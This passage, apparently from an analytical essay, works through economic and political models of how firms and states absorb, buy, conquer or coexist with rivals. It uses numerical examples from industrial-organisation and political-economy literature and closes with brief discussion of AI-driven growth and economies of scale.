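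A rough calculation with the same Cournot firms shows why. In an industry of two, a buyer can pay its only rival 1/9, earn the monopoly profit of 1/4, and keep 0.139, more than the 0.111 it earned before. In an industry of ten, each of the nine sellers knows that if the other eight sell, it can refuse and earn 1/9 as one of two remaining firms. If each asks for 1/9, the buyer would have to pay 1 in total, four times the monopoly profit.

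The buyer could threaten to abandon the purchase unless every firm sells. With three firms, this threat is credible. If one refuses, the other two would lose by merging, so the deal collapses and the firm that refused still earns 1/16. With ten firms, the other nine would still gain by merging, since their joint profit would rise from 0.074 to 0.111, so a firm that refuses can expect the deal to go ahead without it. In this example, the threat stops being credible once there are six firms.

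Kamien and Zang also considered a rule against owning more than half of the firms in an industry, which can prevent even a partial monopoly. Without a regulator, nobody enforces such a rule, so only the holdout problem protects the firms.

That protection depends on the merged firm raising its price and leaving the last seller alone. In a rich-rewarding contest, the last independent ruler is in the worst position because its enemy has already absorbed everyone else. A buyer that can start a price war may be able to put the last seller in a similar position.

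### How a threat changes the price

McGee (1958) doubted that Standard Oil would have used price wars to eliminate competitors, because buying them looked like the better choice. Standard would have lost money in a price war too, but it could profitably have bought a competitor at any price up to the value of the future monopoly profits.

This is a good reason to expect few price wars, but threats can still have an effect. The price of a peaceful sale depends on what would happen without one, just as the terms of a treaty depend on how a war would end.

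Suppose a small firm earns 10 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the firm is worth 100 to its owner. A larger rival threatens a three-year price war in which the small firm would lose 5 a year and have a 60% chance of surviving to earn 10 a year again. Fighting is worth about 30 to the owner, who should accept any offer above that. Without the threat, the owner would refuse anything below 100.

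The threat works only if the larger firm would carry it out. If getting rid of the small firm is worth 150 and the price war costs 15 a year, the larger firm would gain about 3 on average by fighting, so the threat is barely credible. If the price war cost 20 a year, it would lose about 10. It might still fight if it had other competitors to buy, since a price war that lowered five other owners' asking prices by 5 each would save it 25, more than covering the loss.

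There is some evidence that this happened. According to Wiseman, Malcolm Burns found in a 1986 study that predatory pricing significantly reduced the American Tobacco Company's cost of buying its competitors. Burns had earlier studied the company's "plug war" of the mid-1890s, which helped it take control of the chewing tobacco market. Wiseman also cites research on the American Sugar Refining Company, which bought out competitors around 1900 at prices that seem too low for normal competitive conditions.

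A low sale price alone is weak evidence of how much a threat achieved, because the firm may already have been failing. Southern Bell's cheap purchase in Richmond is especially hard to interpret because the owner may have first asked for far more than the business was worth.

### Buying, threatening or attacking

States can choose between purchase and force in much the same way. Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Annexation or Conquest?*, model an empire that wants to take over a neighbouring country and has three options:

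- In an uncoerced annexation, it pays the country's rulers enough to make them agree.
- In a coerced annexation, it sends an army so large that they surrender without fighting.
- In an attempted conquest, it sends a smaller army, and they resist.

If the empire sends an army of size g and the rulers spend h on defence, the empire wins with chance

θg / (θg + h)

This is the standard contest formula with γ = 1, except that each unit of the imperial army counts θ times as much as a unit of defence. The rulers see the army's size, g, before they decide how to respond. If the country is worth w to them, their best choice is to spend √(θgw) − θg on defence. This falls to zero when g reaches w/θ, so an army of that size makes them surrender.

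Suppose the country is worth 100 to its rulers and 150 to the empire, perhaps because the empire would run it better or gain a safer frontier. The empire could pay the rulers 100 and gain 50. The table compares this purchase with sending an army.

| θ | Gain from buying | Gain from sending an army | Empire's best choice | Left for the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 28 | Uncoerced annexation | 100 |
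| 1 | 50 | 56 | Attempted conquest | 6 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | Coerced annexation | 0 |

In the middle row, the empire sends an army of about 56, the rulers spend about 19 on defence, and the empire wins three times in four. The two sides expect to end up with about 62 between them, out of the 150 they could have shared. Both would do better if the empire paid 50 for the country and sent no army. The model excludes this bargain by assuming that peaceful annexation always costs the full 100, however strong the empire is. Grossman and Mendoza suggest bargaining as an extension, and it would probably replace many attempted conquests with purchases for less than 100.

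An empire with too few soldiers to force a surrender may attack instead. In the last row, the empire needs an army of 50 to make the rulers give up. If it can raise only 30, its best option is to attack, and it wins 77% of the time. Grossman and Mendoza use this to explain why the Mongols fought so many wars despite having such effective armies. There were only about a million Mongols at the start of the thirteenth century. Between 1211 and 1215, little more than 110,000 of them defeated a Chinese army of 500,000.

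The Romans used all three strategies. They fought their Italian neighbours for about two centuries, when their soldiers were mostly part-time and nobody yet knew how effective the legions were. In the third and second centuries BC, with a professional army, they took over many Italian and Greek states that surrendered without a battle. On the later northern and eastern frontiers, where the legions were less successful, they mostly paid local rulers to become clients. An exception was Dacia, which the Romans conquered. It was already fairly rich, so Roman rule would have added less to its value.

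Nazi Germany took Austria and Czechoslovakia by threats, once it was clear that Britain and France would not defend them. Poland had a British and French guarantee and refused to give in, so Germany attacked. Hungary and Romania joined the Axis in return for territory or protection.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Grossman and Mendoza have no separate measurements of θ or of the gains from annexation, so they judge both from historians' accounts of cases whose outcome they already know. They think Germany also had a high θ against the Soviet Union, so the model can explain why Germany attacked instead of forcing a surrender only if there were limits on what Germany could mobilise. They also count alliances under Roman or German leadership as annexations, although many of these allies kept their own rulers and armies and were only partly absorbed.

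### Growing by investment or by purchase

An agent known to pay well for its rivals gives others a reason to become rivals. Mermelstein, Nocke and colleagues (2018) found in *Internal versus External Growth in Industries with Scale Economies* that this incentive can cancel a large firm's gains from buying competitors.

In the main computer model, two firms can grow by building capital or by merging. Capital gradually wears out, and each period represents about five years. If two equal firms merge and keep their output the same, their cost per unit falls by 9%. But after every merger, a new firm enters with no capital and can start building.

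| | No mergers | Mergers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Time with only one active firm | 18.6% | 86.0% |
| Average price | 2.15 | 2.26 |
| Average total capital | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Average value of established firms | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| Average value of new firms | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Total value, including customers | 117.5 | 105.8 |

The established firms do slightly worse when they are free to merge, even though they charge higher prices and usually have no competitor. This is because new firms build capital in the hope of selling it to them, which economists call entry for buyout. When one firm has five units of capital and the other has none, the chance that the second firm has some by the next period is 4% if mergers are banned and 57% if they are allowed. A new firm also pays 6 to 7 for each unit of capital, while an established one can often expand for 3 to 6. The industry therefore gets much of its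 capital from the firms that build it least efficiently.

The prospect of a new rival sometimes prevents a merger. Two firms with three units of capital each always merge, but two firms with two units each never do, because a new rival would enter and eliminate the gains from merging.

Growth by investment can also produce a lasting monopoly. Without mergers, a firm with five units of capital and no active rival has an 84% chance of being in a monopoly market five periods (about 25 years) later. But in the model, these monopolies are much less common than those created by buying rivals.

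With three firms, the holdout problem returns, because a firm may refuse a profitable merger in the hope that its two rivals will merge instead. In one of the larger markets that Mermelstein and colleagues studied, a third firm regularly enters and merges with the smaller of the other two, which makes room for another entrant. Absorption recurs there without leading to a monopoly.

Results like these depend on market size. In small markets, which have only one active firm most of the time anyway, allowing mergers does little or no harm to total value. Mermelstein and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the trade-offs and did not estimate them from a real industry, so the 86% is not a forecast of how often free mergers would lead to monopoly.

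### What the absorbed party needs

An owner who sells for a share of the merged unit, rather than for cash, has to trust the buyer afterwards. *Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984) opens with a claim that anyone could monopolise an industry, if the law allowed it, by paying the sellers with a share in the resulting monopoly. Mackay treats this as a problem of expectations and commitments. Firms can at least write contracts that a court will enforce, but states have no such court.

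In the example of the three towns, the threat to leave protects each town's share. A full merger usually removes that threat because the new owner controls the soldiers and the treasury, so the promised share becomes another commitment problem.

Suppose the rulers in Grossman and Mendoza's model value independence at 100 and agree to join the empire for yearly payments worth 120 in total. Once they have disbanded most of their army, a revolt would be worth only 40 to them, so the empire could reduce the payments to that level without provoking one. The rulers should therefore insist on at least 60 in advance. If the empire can raise only 45, the annexation fails, although it would have created a joint gain of 50.

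The rulers could also keep enough of their army to make a revolt worth 55, so that 45 in advance would be enough. Rome's clients had this kind of protection. Many kept substantial forces, and Grossman and Mendoza point out that each side could make its own obligations depend on the other's performance. But the Romans could also take land from a client. Augustus rewarded King Herod of Judea with part of a neighbouring plateau, which he took from another client, Zenodorus, who had failed to stop his subjects' raids.

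Hungary kept its own government and army when it joined the Axis. It also received much of its reward early, in land that nearly doubled its 1920 territory. Germany occupied the country anyway in 1944.

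## Can a lead grow into sole possession without any fighting?

An agent that grows faster than its rivals may not have to attack, threaten or buy them. Whether a lead widens by itself depends on how the growth rate changes with size.

Suppose two agents hold 2 units and 1 unit, and each grows by 10% a period. After ten periods they hold about 5.2 and 2.6, so the ratio is still 2 to 1. The ratio widens if the growth rate rises with size. For example, if each agent's growth rate is 0.1 times its size x, then the amount it gains per period, x', is

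x' = 0.1x²

The larger agent now starts out growing at 20% a period and the smaller one at 10%. An agent that starts with x₀ units has x₀ / (1 − 0.1x₀t) after t periods:

| Periods | Larger agent | Smaller agent | Larger agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger agent an infinite size at period 5, so it can only describe real growth for a while. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2, the ratio grows much more slowly, reaching only 2.06 after four periods and 4.2 after fifty. If the exponent is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.14 after a hundred periods. The ratio grows when the exponent is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, the same threshold as for decisiveness in the conquest game.

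The smaller agent has lost nothing here and has nearly doubled in size. Its rival's lead becomes dangerous if the two later fight, since at γ = 2 the larger agent's chance of winning rises from 80% at the start to 97% after four periods. The lead is also dangerous if both agents depend on the same customers or land, because one agent's growth then leaves less for the other.

### How a market locks in

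According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if every firm in a market had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever firm "first gets a good start". Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that small chance events can determine which firm that is.

Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the mechanism. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable with every buyer who has already chosen it. A buyer who prefers A will still choose B if

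r × (number using B − number using A) > value of the preference for A

where r is the value that each earlier buyer adds. Suppose r is 2 and every buyer's preference is worth 19. Once either technology is 10 buyers ahead, everyone chooses it, and the other never gets another buyer. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one at random, so it is certain to reach 10 eventually, on average after 100 buyers. If the buyers who prefer A are harder to persuade, and switch only when B is 20 ahead, A wins two times in three. The winner isn't necessarily the better technology.

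Lock-in requires the benefits of adoption to grow large enough to outweigh differences in taste. If each technology stopped improving once its improvements were worth 15, buyers with a preference worth 19 would always choose their favorite, and the two technologies would share the market. They would also share it under diminishing returns, because buyers would move to whichever was behind. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites fill up.

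He thinks petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Steam might have been the better choice if engineers had developed it as far, but that is difficult to test now. In cotton spinning, by contrast, two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

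Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices to help the one that is behind. A firm that is behind can cut its own prices, so the leader keeps its lead only if the follower has less reason than the leader to compete for the next customer.

### Which side tries harder?

In many industries, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, a relation economists call the learning curve. A sale is then worth more than its immediate profit, because it makes later units cheaper to produce.

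Suppose one firm is a step ahead, and the next sale will either put it two steps ahead or bring its rival level. If it gets two steps ahead, its future profits are worth 100 and its rival's 5. If the rival draws level, each firm's are worth 40. Winning the sale is therefore worth 60 to the leader but only 35 to the follower, so the leader can afford to offer a lower price. If each firm's future profits were worth 60 when level, the follower would have more at stake, 55 against 40, and the gap would tend to close.

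In general, the leader has more at stake if the two firms' combined value is higher when they are unequal than when they are level. Here the unequal firms are worth 105 together, while level firms are worth 80 in the first case and 120 in the second. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, finds that this condition underlies several earlier results on when leaders pull away, including those from a learning-curve model he published with Michael Riordan in 1994.

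Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, also count the cost of each firm's effort to get ahead. They find that competition tends to move in the direction where joint profits minus joint effort costs are greater. In the second case above, suppose that level firms each spend 10 on racing and stop once one is two steps ahead. The level firms' combined value falls from 120 to 100, which is less than 105, so the leader again has more at stake. But this is only a tendency, and Budd and colleagues also found possible equilibria in which the pattern of effort reinforces itself and the follower works harder, even though every other influence favours the leader.

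Cabral shows that a lead can widen even if total profits stay the same. In his model, two firms with fixed research budgets choose between two lines of research. Suppose one line has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 40% chance. If both firms choose the better line, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them never changes. If the follower chooses the other line, the gap narrows 20% of the time and widens 30% of the time. The follower tends to fall further behind, but it has a chance to catch up, which it wouldn't have if it copied the leader.

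He compares this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leading boat does best by copying the other's moves. His main proof applies only when the leader is already far ahead and the lines of research are almost equally promising. He suspects that races with more than two competitors work differently.

### Two equilibria from the same costs

Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2011), in *The Economics of Predation*, calculated what two firms would charge if they looked ahead and their costs fell with experience. One buyer arrives each period. A new firm's unit cost is 10, and it falls by a quarter each time the firm's experience doubles, down to about 3.25. After each sale, either firm can sell its assets and leave, and a new firm can pay a setup cost to fill an empty place.

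A firm may charge less than the price that would maximise its immediate profit because a sale gives it experience and also keeps that experience from its rival. Suppose a unit costs the firm 10 and the experience from selling it is worth 12. Suppose also that the rival would certainly make the sale if the firm didn't, and that preventing this is worth 8 to the firm. The firm should then set its price as if its cost were 10 − 12 − 8 = −10, so the price can fall below zero.

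Besanko and colleagues found three equilibria for the same costs and demand. The table compares the most aggressive equilibrium with the most accommodating. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly.

| | Aggressive | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Price when both firms are new | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Long-run concentration | 0.96 | 0.50 |
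| Long-run average price | 8.26 | 5.24 |
| Long-run gain to buyers per period | 1.99 | 5.46 |
| Present value of all gains to buyers | 104 | 109 |

In the aggressive equilibrium, each new firm offers the first buyer almost 35 to take its product. The firm that makes the sale then charges between 0.08 and 1.24 while its rival has sold nothing. The rival has a 22% chance of leaving in each of these periods. Once it leaves, the winner raises its price, and no new firm enters. Buyers lose much less overall than the long-run prices suggest because the early ones pay so little.

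In the accommodating equilibrium, the first price is still only about half the cost, but a follower stays in the market and eventually learns as much as the leader. The firms' expectations determine which equilibrium occurs. A follower that expects very low prices to continue has good reason to leave, which makes low prices worthwhile for the leader. If the leader expects the follower to stay, such low prices would waste money.

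This model often has several equilibria. With the other numbers unchanged, it has more than one whenever costs fall by at least 20% with each doubling of experience. Besanko and colleagues generally find aggressive equilibria where costs fall steeply with experience, products are similar and a firm can sell its assets for a good price. They didn't estimate their numbers from a particular industry, so we can't infer from the results how often real leaders behave this way.

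The followers in this model never run out of money, unlike the bankrupt firms in Wiseman's price wars. They leave because they can get more by selling their assets than by staying. If leaving always cost them money, no price could drive them out. The model therefore fits states poorly, because rulers can rarely sell their country's assets and go elsewhere.

### When two competitors can share a habitat

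Ecologists have a general condition for when two competitors can live off the same environment. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, which date from the 1920s, two species grow until they run out of room. Suppose species X could reach a population of K on its own, species Y could reach L, and each unit of one takes up as much of the other's room as c units of the other would. If r is the growth rate of both species when they are rare, their growth rates at populations x and y are

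X: r × (1 − (x + cy) / K)

Y: r × (1 − (y + cx) / L)

X and Y persist together if each limits its own growth more than the other's. An extra unit of X lowers X's growth rate by r/K and Y's by rc/L, so 1/K must be greater than c/L. Likewise, 1/L must be greater than c/K. If X and Y need exactly the same resources, c is 1, and the two conditions can't both hold.

Suppose c is 0.5 and Y could reach 100 on its own. If X could reach 150, the two settle at about 133 and 33, whichever led at the start. If X could reach 250, it limits Y more than it limits itself, and Y dies out. The dividing line is 200. So a weaker competitor can survive next to a stronger one if their needs differ enough, but the larger the gap in strength, the more their needs must differ. This may be why the two cotton-spinning machines lasted together.

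If neither condition holds, whichever population gets ahead wins, as in Arthur's model. With K and L both at 100 and c at 1.5, two equal populations could stay at 40 each, but any lead would grow until only one population was left.

### What closes a gap

Imitation can help a follower catch up because copying a discovery is usually easier than making one. Jovanovic and MacDonald call the spread of technology an "equalizer" and find that inequality triggers it, since firms that are behind have more to copy.

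In the example of 2 units and 1, suppose the smaller agent also gains 0.3 times the gap each period by copying the larger one. After four periods it has about 5.9 units instead of 1.7. But the ratio of the larger agent's units to the smaller's falls only to about 1.6, when the smaller agent reaches 3 units, and then rises, because copying at a constant rate can't keep up with accelerating growth. Spillovers, in which some of the leader's experience reaches its rivals without any effort by them, would have the same effect as copying in this calculation.

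Forgetting is less reliable, since it narrows the gap only if the leader loses a larger share of what it has each period, perhaps because advanced knowledge is harder to keep up. If both agents lose the same share, the ratio still widens, but more slowly. With a loss of 15%, the agent that starts with 2 units still grows, while the agent that starts with 1 unit shrinks. After four periods they have about 2.8 and 0.8 units, a ratio of 3.5 instead of the 6 it would be without forgetting.

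Saturation protects the smaller agent better if each agent has its own limit. Suppose each stops growing at 10 units. The larger agent gets there after four periods, when it is six times the size of the smaller one, and the smaller one gets there after nine. The smaller agent therefore catches up unless the larger one uses its lead in the meantime. In the learning-curve model, a follower that survives long enough can likewise reach the same lowest cost as the leader. A shared limit, such as the size of a market, doesn't protect the follower in this way, because the leader may fill the market first.

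### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In its 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the research organisation Forethought applies an equation of the same form as x' = 0.1x² to national output. The essay assumes that AI will be able to do both mental and physical work, so that countries can turn output into more labour and grow faster as they get larger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a theory that the richest economies have grown at a steady rate so far because the number of researchers kept rising while each further advance became harder to make. It calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

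Even with accelerating growth, the largest country might not outgrow the others, because they could trade with each other and grow as one economy. Suppose one agent starts with 2 units of resources and two others start with 1.1 each. After four periods, the largest has 10 and the smaller two have about 2 each if they grow separately. If the smaller two pool their resources, they have 18 together. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

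The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought is least certain about this part of the argument. The government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, which would hurt its economy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would be much easier to keep if AI systems did all the research, because no human would know enough to leak them.

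Forethought also considers how a winning bloc could split. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start, like the weaker partners in Acemoglu and colleagues' coalition model. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

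The essay deliberately leaves out war. A country that expected its share of world output to fall from 40% to almost nothing would resemble the declining side in the preventive-war model, and might attack while it could still win.

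## Why would a dominant agent leave weaker ones in place?

An agent that has outgrown its rivals may be able to conquer them at little risk and still prefer not to. Conquered land needs governors, tax collectors and soldiers, and its people may produce less than they did before. The dominant agent gains by absorbing a weaker one only if

value of direct control − cost of conquest − cost of rule > what trade or tribute would yield anyway

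Suppose an empire is certain to win a war against a neighbouring province. The conquest would cost 60 once, and direct rule would then bring in 40 a year in tax and cost 22 a year in administration. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a single cost of 60 is equivalent to 6 a year forever, so conquest would yield a net 12 a year. The empire could instead demand a tribute of 16 a year and spend an average of 2 a year making sure the province pays and stays quiet, which would yield a net 14 a year.

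| Yearly figures | Direct rule | Tribute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 16 |
| Cost of governing or supervising | 22 | 2 |
| Cost of conquest, spread over time | 6 | 0 |
| Left for the empire | 12 | 14 |

Tribute brings in less than half as much revenue as direct rule but leaves the empire better off. The province has reason to pay, because if it refused, the empire would still gain 12 a year by conquering it. A more patient empire would absorb the province, because at δ = 0.95 the conquest costs only 3 a year and direct rule yields 15.

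### What makes a large unit expensive to rule

The most obvious reason is that distant territory is harder to govern. Orders and troops take longer to reach a remote province, taxes take longer to come back, and officials in the capital know less about what happens there. The ruler therefore has to delegate, but a governor with enough soldiers to maintain order may also have enough to refuse to send taxes to the capital.

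Differing preferences also make absorption less attractive. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, points out that people who like different food can each buy their own, but everyone in a state must live under the same laws and foreign policy. Suppose three regions of equal population, North, Centre and South, each spend 30 a year on a government of their own. In a union they could share one government, and each would pay 10 instead. But the union follows the Centre's preferences, which is as bad for the North and the South as losing 25 each. Both would rather leave, although the union is worth 10 more in total than independence.

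The Centre could pay each of the others 8.3 a year to stay, and all three would gain 3.3. But the others might not trust it to keep paying, which is another commitment problem. Italy dealt with this problem in its German-speaking province of Bolzano by signing a treaty with Austria in 1971 that promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

If nobody pays, the outer regions may resist. Together they have 10 a year at stake, and the Centre has 20. In Spolaore's model of such a war, which uses the standard contest formula with γ = 1, the outer regions win one time in three. The two sides spend a total of 6.7 on fighting, which on average cancels the gain from a two-thirds chance of keeping a union worth 10. If the outer regions lost 50 each by belonging to the union, they would win three times in four.

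### How many countries would there be?

In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) asked how many countries this trade-off between economies of scale and diversity would produce. In their model, people live along a line, and their distance from the capital represents both physical distance and difference in preferences.

Suppose 1,000 people live one kilometre apart along a line, each government costs 10,000 a year, and each kilometre from the capital costs a person 1 a year. In a country of s people with a central capital, each person pays 10,000 / s in tax and an average of s / 4 for distance. The sum of these two costs is lowest when s is 200, which divides the population into five countries.

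| Number of countries | Tax per person | Average cost of distance | Average total | Total for a person at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 250 | 260 | 510 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 7 | 70 | 36 | 106 | 141 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 150 |

Voters would approve more than five countries. If a sixth country formed and everyone redrew the borders evenly, taxes would rise by 10, but half the people in each country would save at least 16.7 in distance costs. Majorities would also approve a seventh country, but not an eighth. In general, voting produces about 1.4 times (√2) the efficient number, because the majority ignores the losses of people who already live near a capital. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that there will be too many countries unless some scheme compensates those who live far from the centre.

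Dictators draw different borders. Suppose a ruler takes as much as possible, but must keep a certain share of the population content to stay in power. The cheapest people to satisfy are those nearest the capital. If borders maximise the rulers' total income, the same numbers give these results:

| Share each ruler must satisfy | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 2 |
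| 2% | 1 |

So diversity protects weaker groups only if they can punish a ruler who ignores them. A ruler who can ignore nearly everyone has no reason to stop expanding until the world is a single empire. David Friedman, reviewing a later book by Alesina and Spolaore for the Independent Institute, objects that a dictator may need to keep everybody above some minimum so that nobody has enough reason to revolt. The first row of the table covers this case, in which dictatorship produces as many countries as voting does.

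Friedman also doubts that voting always produces too many countries. If the disadvantages of distance rose steeply near the border, a small minority in a large country could suffer badly but lack the votes to leave. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, lets countries choose how much to spend on public services and finds that they can end up too small or too large.

The evidence on economies of scale is mixed too. Government spending is a smaller share of output in larger countries, but Friedman notes that the pattern is clear for schooling, where size should hardly matter, and not statistically significant for defence, where it should matter most. He adds that even a small nation is as large as a big firm and has similar administrative problems, so growing beyond that size may bring no further gains.

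### Tribute and indirect rule

An empire can avoid much of the expense and effort of governing a province by leaving in charge a local ruler who knows it and already has officials there. This is called indirect rule. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) gives Rome's client states, the Ottoman Empire and British colonial government as examples.

The empire can see revolts but not how hard the local ruler tries to prevent them. Suppose that keeping order costs him 4 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious revolt from 40% to 10%. If the empire sends an army after each revolt, he will make the effort as long as the punishment costs him more than 4 / 0.3, or about 13. If each expedition costs the empire 20, it spends an average of 2 a year, as in the first example, compared with 22 for direct rule.

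In equilibrium the chief always makes the effort, so the empire punishes only people who did what it wanted. It must still carry out the punishment, or the chief would stop trying. Padró i Miquel and Yared find that the dominant side's best policy includes repeated interventions, even though they harm it too. But it can't commit to them in advance, and will intervene only if it expects cooperation to resume. The harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation has to resume. They quote the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote that the Turks were too few to hunt down rebels, so they made village chiefs hand them over. He wrote that an occasional massacre was enough to serve as a warning for decades.

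This is a poor form of coexistence for the weaker side. The chief keeps his position and some of his income, but the empire already controls part of the province's resources and can invade whenever something goes wrong.

### Why a secure ruler leaves subjects productive

A ruler who takes everything leaves people no reason to produce. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) contrasts roving bandits, who plunder and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down and taxes the same people every year. In 1920s China, people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently much preferred him to roving bandits, although he taxed them heavily.

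Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 if they paid no tax, and output falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. A rate of 20% brings in 16, a rate of 50% brings in 25, and a rate of 80% brings in 16. The ruler does best at 50%, which leaves his subjects with 25. He also gains by building roads or suppressing bandits, as long as each unit he spends raises output by more than 2.

This restraint depends on the ruler's patience. Suppose a ruler can either seize a mill worth 100 or leave it alone and collect 15 a year in tax. The future tax is worth 150 to a ruler with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, who leaves the mill alone, but only 75 to one with a δ of 0.8, who seizes it. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to fall soon behaves like a roving bandit, taking whatever he can. A ruler's promise not to seize property is never fully credible, since no court can overrule him.

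Even a secure ruler's restraint protects only what people produce. Olson compares the ruler to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection. Such a rancher has no reason to set the cattle free. Olson's argument can also give the ruler a reason to absorb a tributary. An empire that collects a fixed tribute gains nothing from a new road in the province. If it taxed the province directly at 40%, it would gain from any road that added more than 2.5 units of output for each unit spent.

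Real rulers may not be so calculating. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson himself thinks much of the damage autocrats do comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who values territory for its own sake may conquer a province that costs more to govern than it yields in tax.

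### Gains from difference

Separate agents may produce more than a single owner could get from the same resources. They may have different skills, or produce more when they keep what they earn. Friedman adds that small nations have to compete for citizens and capital, which pushes them towards better laws.

Suppose a strong agent and a weak one trade with each other and produce 120 a year, of which the strong agent gets 80 and the weak one 40. They would produce only 100 under a single owner. If conquest costs the equivalent of 6 a year, the strong agent would get 94 a year after absorbing the weak one, compared with 80 from trade, so it attacks even though total output would fall by 20 a year.

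The weak agent can prevent conquest by offering better terms. If it gives up 20 a year, the strong agent has 100 and the weak one keeps 20, so both do better than they would after a conquest. When the agents' differences produce a gain, some ways of dividing the total leave both better off than conquest would, but the present division may not be one of them. Firms are in a similar position when their joint profit is higher than a monopolist's.

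Trade also lets the strong agent sell to the weak one's people without ruling them. *Economic integration and political disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) argues that being large helps a country most when trade barriers confine firms to their home market, and that even small groups can prosper on their own under free trade. Spolaore reports that size has less effect on income and growth in more open countries.

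Small countries depend on others to keep their markets open. Spolaore and Etro both describe two self-reinforcing situations, one with large, closed countries and one with small, open ones. A small country that prospers under open trade could find independence very expensive if its larger neighbours raised their tariffs.

### What if the costs of rule fall?

The empire in the first example takes tribute partly because direct rule costs 22 a year. If that cost fell below 20 and the tribute stayed at 16, the empire would do better to absorb the province, though the province could offer more tribute.

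Suppose the local ruler can collect the same 40 in tax at a cost of only 10. That leaves 30 to divide between him and the empire.

| Empire's cost of direct rule | Empire's yearly gain from conquest | Smallest tribute that prevents conquest | Left for the local ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 16 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | 28 | 30 | 0 |

The province can survive even if the empire could govern it as cheaply as the local ruler does, because tribute also avoids the cost of conquest. That protection may not last, because a local ruler with only 4 left a year can't afford much of an army. If conquest became free, no tribute would prevent it once direct rule cost less than 12. As in Fearon's model of gradual concessions, each payment may weaken the province's position in the next round of bargaining.

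A larger surplus can make weaker agents worth taking over, just as their becoming easier to rule can. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate another tribe, since captives produced too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. These tribes coexisted only until farming produced a surplus worth taxing.

Rulers can also reduce differences in preferences. Spolaore observes that the autocratic Ottoman government could tolerate very diverse minorities, while more democratic governments, which had to care about their citizens' preferences, often tried to make those preferences more alike through education, propaganda or repression. If such efforts succeed, a large state becomes easier to hold together.

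External threats also favour larger countries, which can share the cost of defence among more people. In Alesina and Spolaore's *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, countries break up when international conflict becomes less likely. A dominant state that keeps the peace could therefore make it easier for small states to survive.

Free trade alone does not guarantee that small states will last. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1946 to 193 in 2012, while trade expanded greatly. But trade also expanded between 1830 and 1914, and *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 in that period. In the paper's account, countries first become larger as trade grows and later become smaller.

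*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of human mental work, could remove most of the internal costs that limit the size of organisations. Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, whose goals differ from the company's and from each other's. Copies of one AI system with the same goals could tell each other the truth, so a company staffed by them could grow much larger, and a country that put its whole economy under one system might outcompete the rest. Rohin Shah replied that a large plan is hard to communicate even among workers who share its goals, that a company's divisions would no longer face outside competitors, and that laws against monopoly would still apply. He also asked what would make a less efficient country disappear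 if nobody attacked it. Wei Dai answered that divisions could keep separate accounts and that inefficient countries would survive but lose influence. Shah came to agree that conflicting goals are probably the larger source of costs. But Wei Dai acknowledged that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he took their mistake as a warning about predictions like his own.

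## Which outcome lasts when chance is allowed for, and what does history show?

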